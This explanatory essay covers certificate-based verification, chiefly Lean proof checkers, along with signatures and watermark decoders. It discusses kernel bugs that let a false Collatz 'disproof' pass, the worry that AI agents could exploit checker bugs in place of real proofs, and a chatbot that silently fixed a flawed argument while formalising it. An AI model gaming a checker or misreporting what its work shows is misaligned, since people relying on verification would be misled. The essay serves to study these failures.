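Content detectors, watermark decoders and AI judges are statistical verifiers, which estimate a verdict from learned patterns. Other verifiers require a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an item and that a program can check by fixed rules. A digital signature, for example, certifies that the holder of a secret key approved this exact file. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the certificate is a complete proof. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust it beforehand (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*).

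A statistical verifier will misjudge some items even when it works as designed, and a patient attacker can search for them. Lean, a formal proof checker, avoids this problem if its logic is consistent and its kernel has no bugs. A false mathematical statement then has no valid proof, and the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, however many an attacker makes. Training a model against such a checker therefore can't teach the model to prove something false.

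Forged signatures exist in principle, but designers make them impractical to find. A typical scheme is designed so that finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps per second. An attacker has to steal the key, trick its owner into signing, or discover a weakness in the mathematics instead.

A certificate is useful only when someone can state a claim exactly and supply evidence that a program can check. Nobody can write a formal proof that a student wrote an essay or that a photographed event wasn't staged. A signature can support such a claim, but its reliability then depends on the signer, as the misused code-signing certificates and the Nikon camera flaw showed.

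### Bugs in the checker

The program that checks the certificates can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had a different gap, and the false proof happened to fit through both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so a current version would have rejected the proof. De Moura, Lean's creator, writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda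 bug.

Two checkers with different bugs protect strongly against accidents, but the layering calculation gives reason to worry about an attacker, who needs only one item that passes both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) goes further and compares carrying proofs around for independent checking to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof the main one had missed.

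That criticism was fair when it appeared on 30 July, but newer evidence weakens it. De Moura reports that an AI system at OpenAI later searched Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs don't share most of their faults, but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would help in practice.

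The developers' longer-term answer is a checker with a proof of its own reliability. AI models wrote one called con-leche and proved it consistent, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. So Breitner had AI translate the checker into another programming language, so that a compiler bug would matter only if it occurred in both languages' compilers. The proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it was checked by Lean's older kernel.

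Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner calls this concern theoretical because he has not yet seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked.

Code outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical short proof of the theorem next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for finished proofs. The fake proof exploited a bug in how Lean handles text, and Ilunga stresses that the kernel's logic was sound. Signature-like systems have similar problems. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that a missing check in a library let people forge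 proofs of certain calculations, although the underlying proof system did not have this flaw.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for different levels of suspicion. The blue check marks are enough for everyday work by honest people. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs fall in the same category as malicious ones. For the highest risks, it recommends building the proof in an isolated environment and running several checkers on the result.

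### Secrecy or open scrutiny?

Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after receiving the report. Outsiders could find the bug because anyone can read the kernel's code, and programmers have now written 36 checkers for Lean proofs. Attackers can read the code too, but once the developers fix a mistake, nobody can use it against people who install the update.

Google would gain less by publishing SynthID's decoder. Anyone with a copy could test as many images as they liked to find ones it misjudges. Gowal and colleagues expect this would make watermarks particularly easy to remove. Retraining the decoder might correct the errors people had found, but new ones would probably take their place, because a trained network always has some.

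Cryptographers usually publish their methods and keep only a short key secret, since a leaked key is easy to replace. A trained decoder doesn't separate method from key so neatly. An attacker most wants the numbers the decoder learned in training, and replacing them doesn't change the marks already in circulation. So secrecy makes sense for SynthID, at least for now. Gowal and colleagues hope that future watermarks can use cryptographic signatures, so that anybody could check a mark safely.

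Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a verifier, as The Intercept's reporters found with the White House image. The secrecy may not last, and some of the image fingerprinting methods had little else to protect them.

The EU's code requires signatories to give the public a free way to check for their marks, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. They can publish a standard, release software or run an online service. For a watermark like SynthID, the online service seems safest, because the company can limit queries and update the decoder. Independent testers could have more access than the public, so that people don't have to take the company's error rates on trust.

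### What did the checker actually check?

Neither openness nor extra checkers will help if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended theorem.

Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might copy this into Lean using its standard type for natural numbers. But that type includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

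That mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the resulting statement. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove. If an author accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof of it.

A valid proof can also establish less than the paper's headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project found that for about 38 of 290 results with code, or 13%, the Lean files don't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the missing code doesn't make the papers wrong. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a title could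 easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

A smaller case suggests that such overstatement is more common than kernel failure. In response to the Xena post, the website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. One website isn't a representative sample, and the site was describing its own results, with no sign of an attempt to deceive. But for someone who did want to deceive, overstating a real proof would be much easier than finding a bug in six kernels.

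Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the formal proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot corrected the error without saying so. Lean accepted the corrected proof, which showed that the statement was true but not that the original argument worked.

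Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate, because Lean never checked the stronger version.

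The manual's strictest procedure deals with part of this problem. A person who needs the result writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents an author from substituting an easier theorem, but the trusted file must still be correct.

A Lean expert can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. Reading the statement is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that the company Axiom recently announced it had proved in Lean. The definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since many random mistakes in them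 would have made it false and impossible to prove. The proof is much weaker evidence against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.
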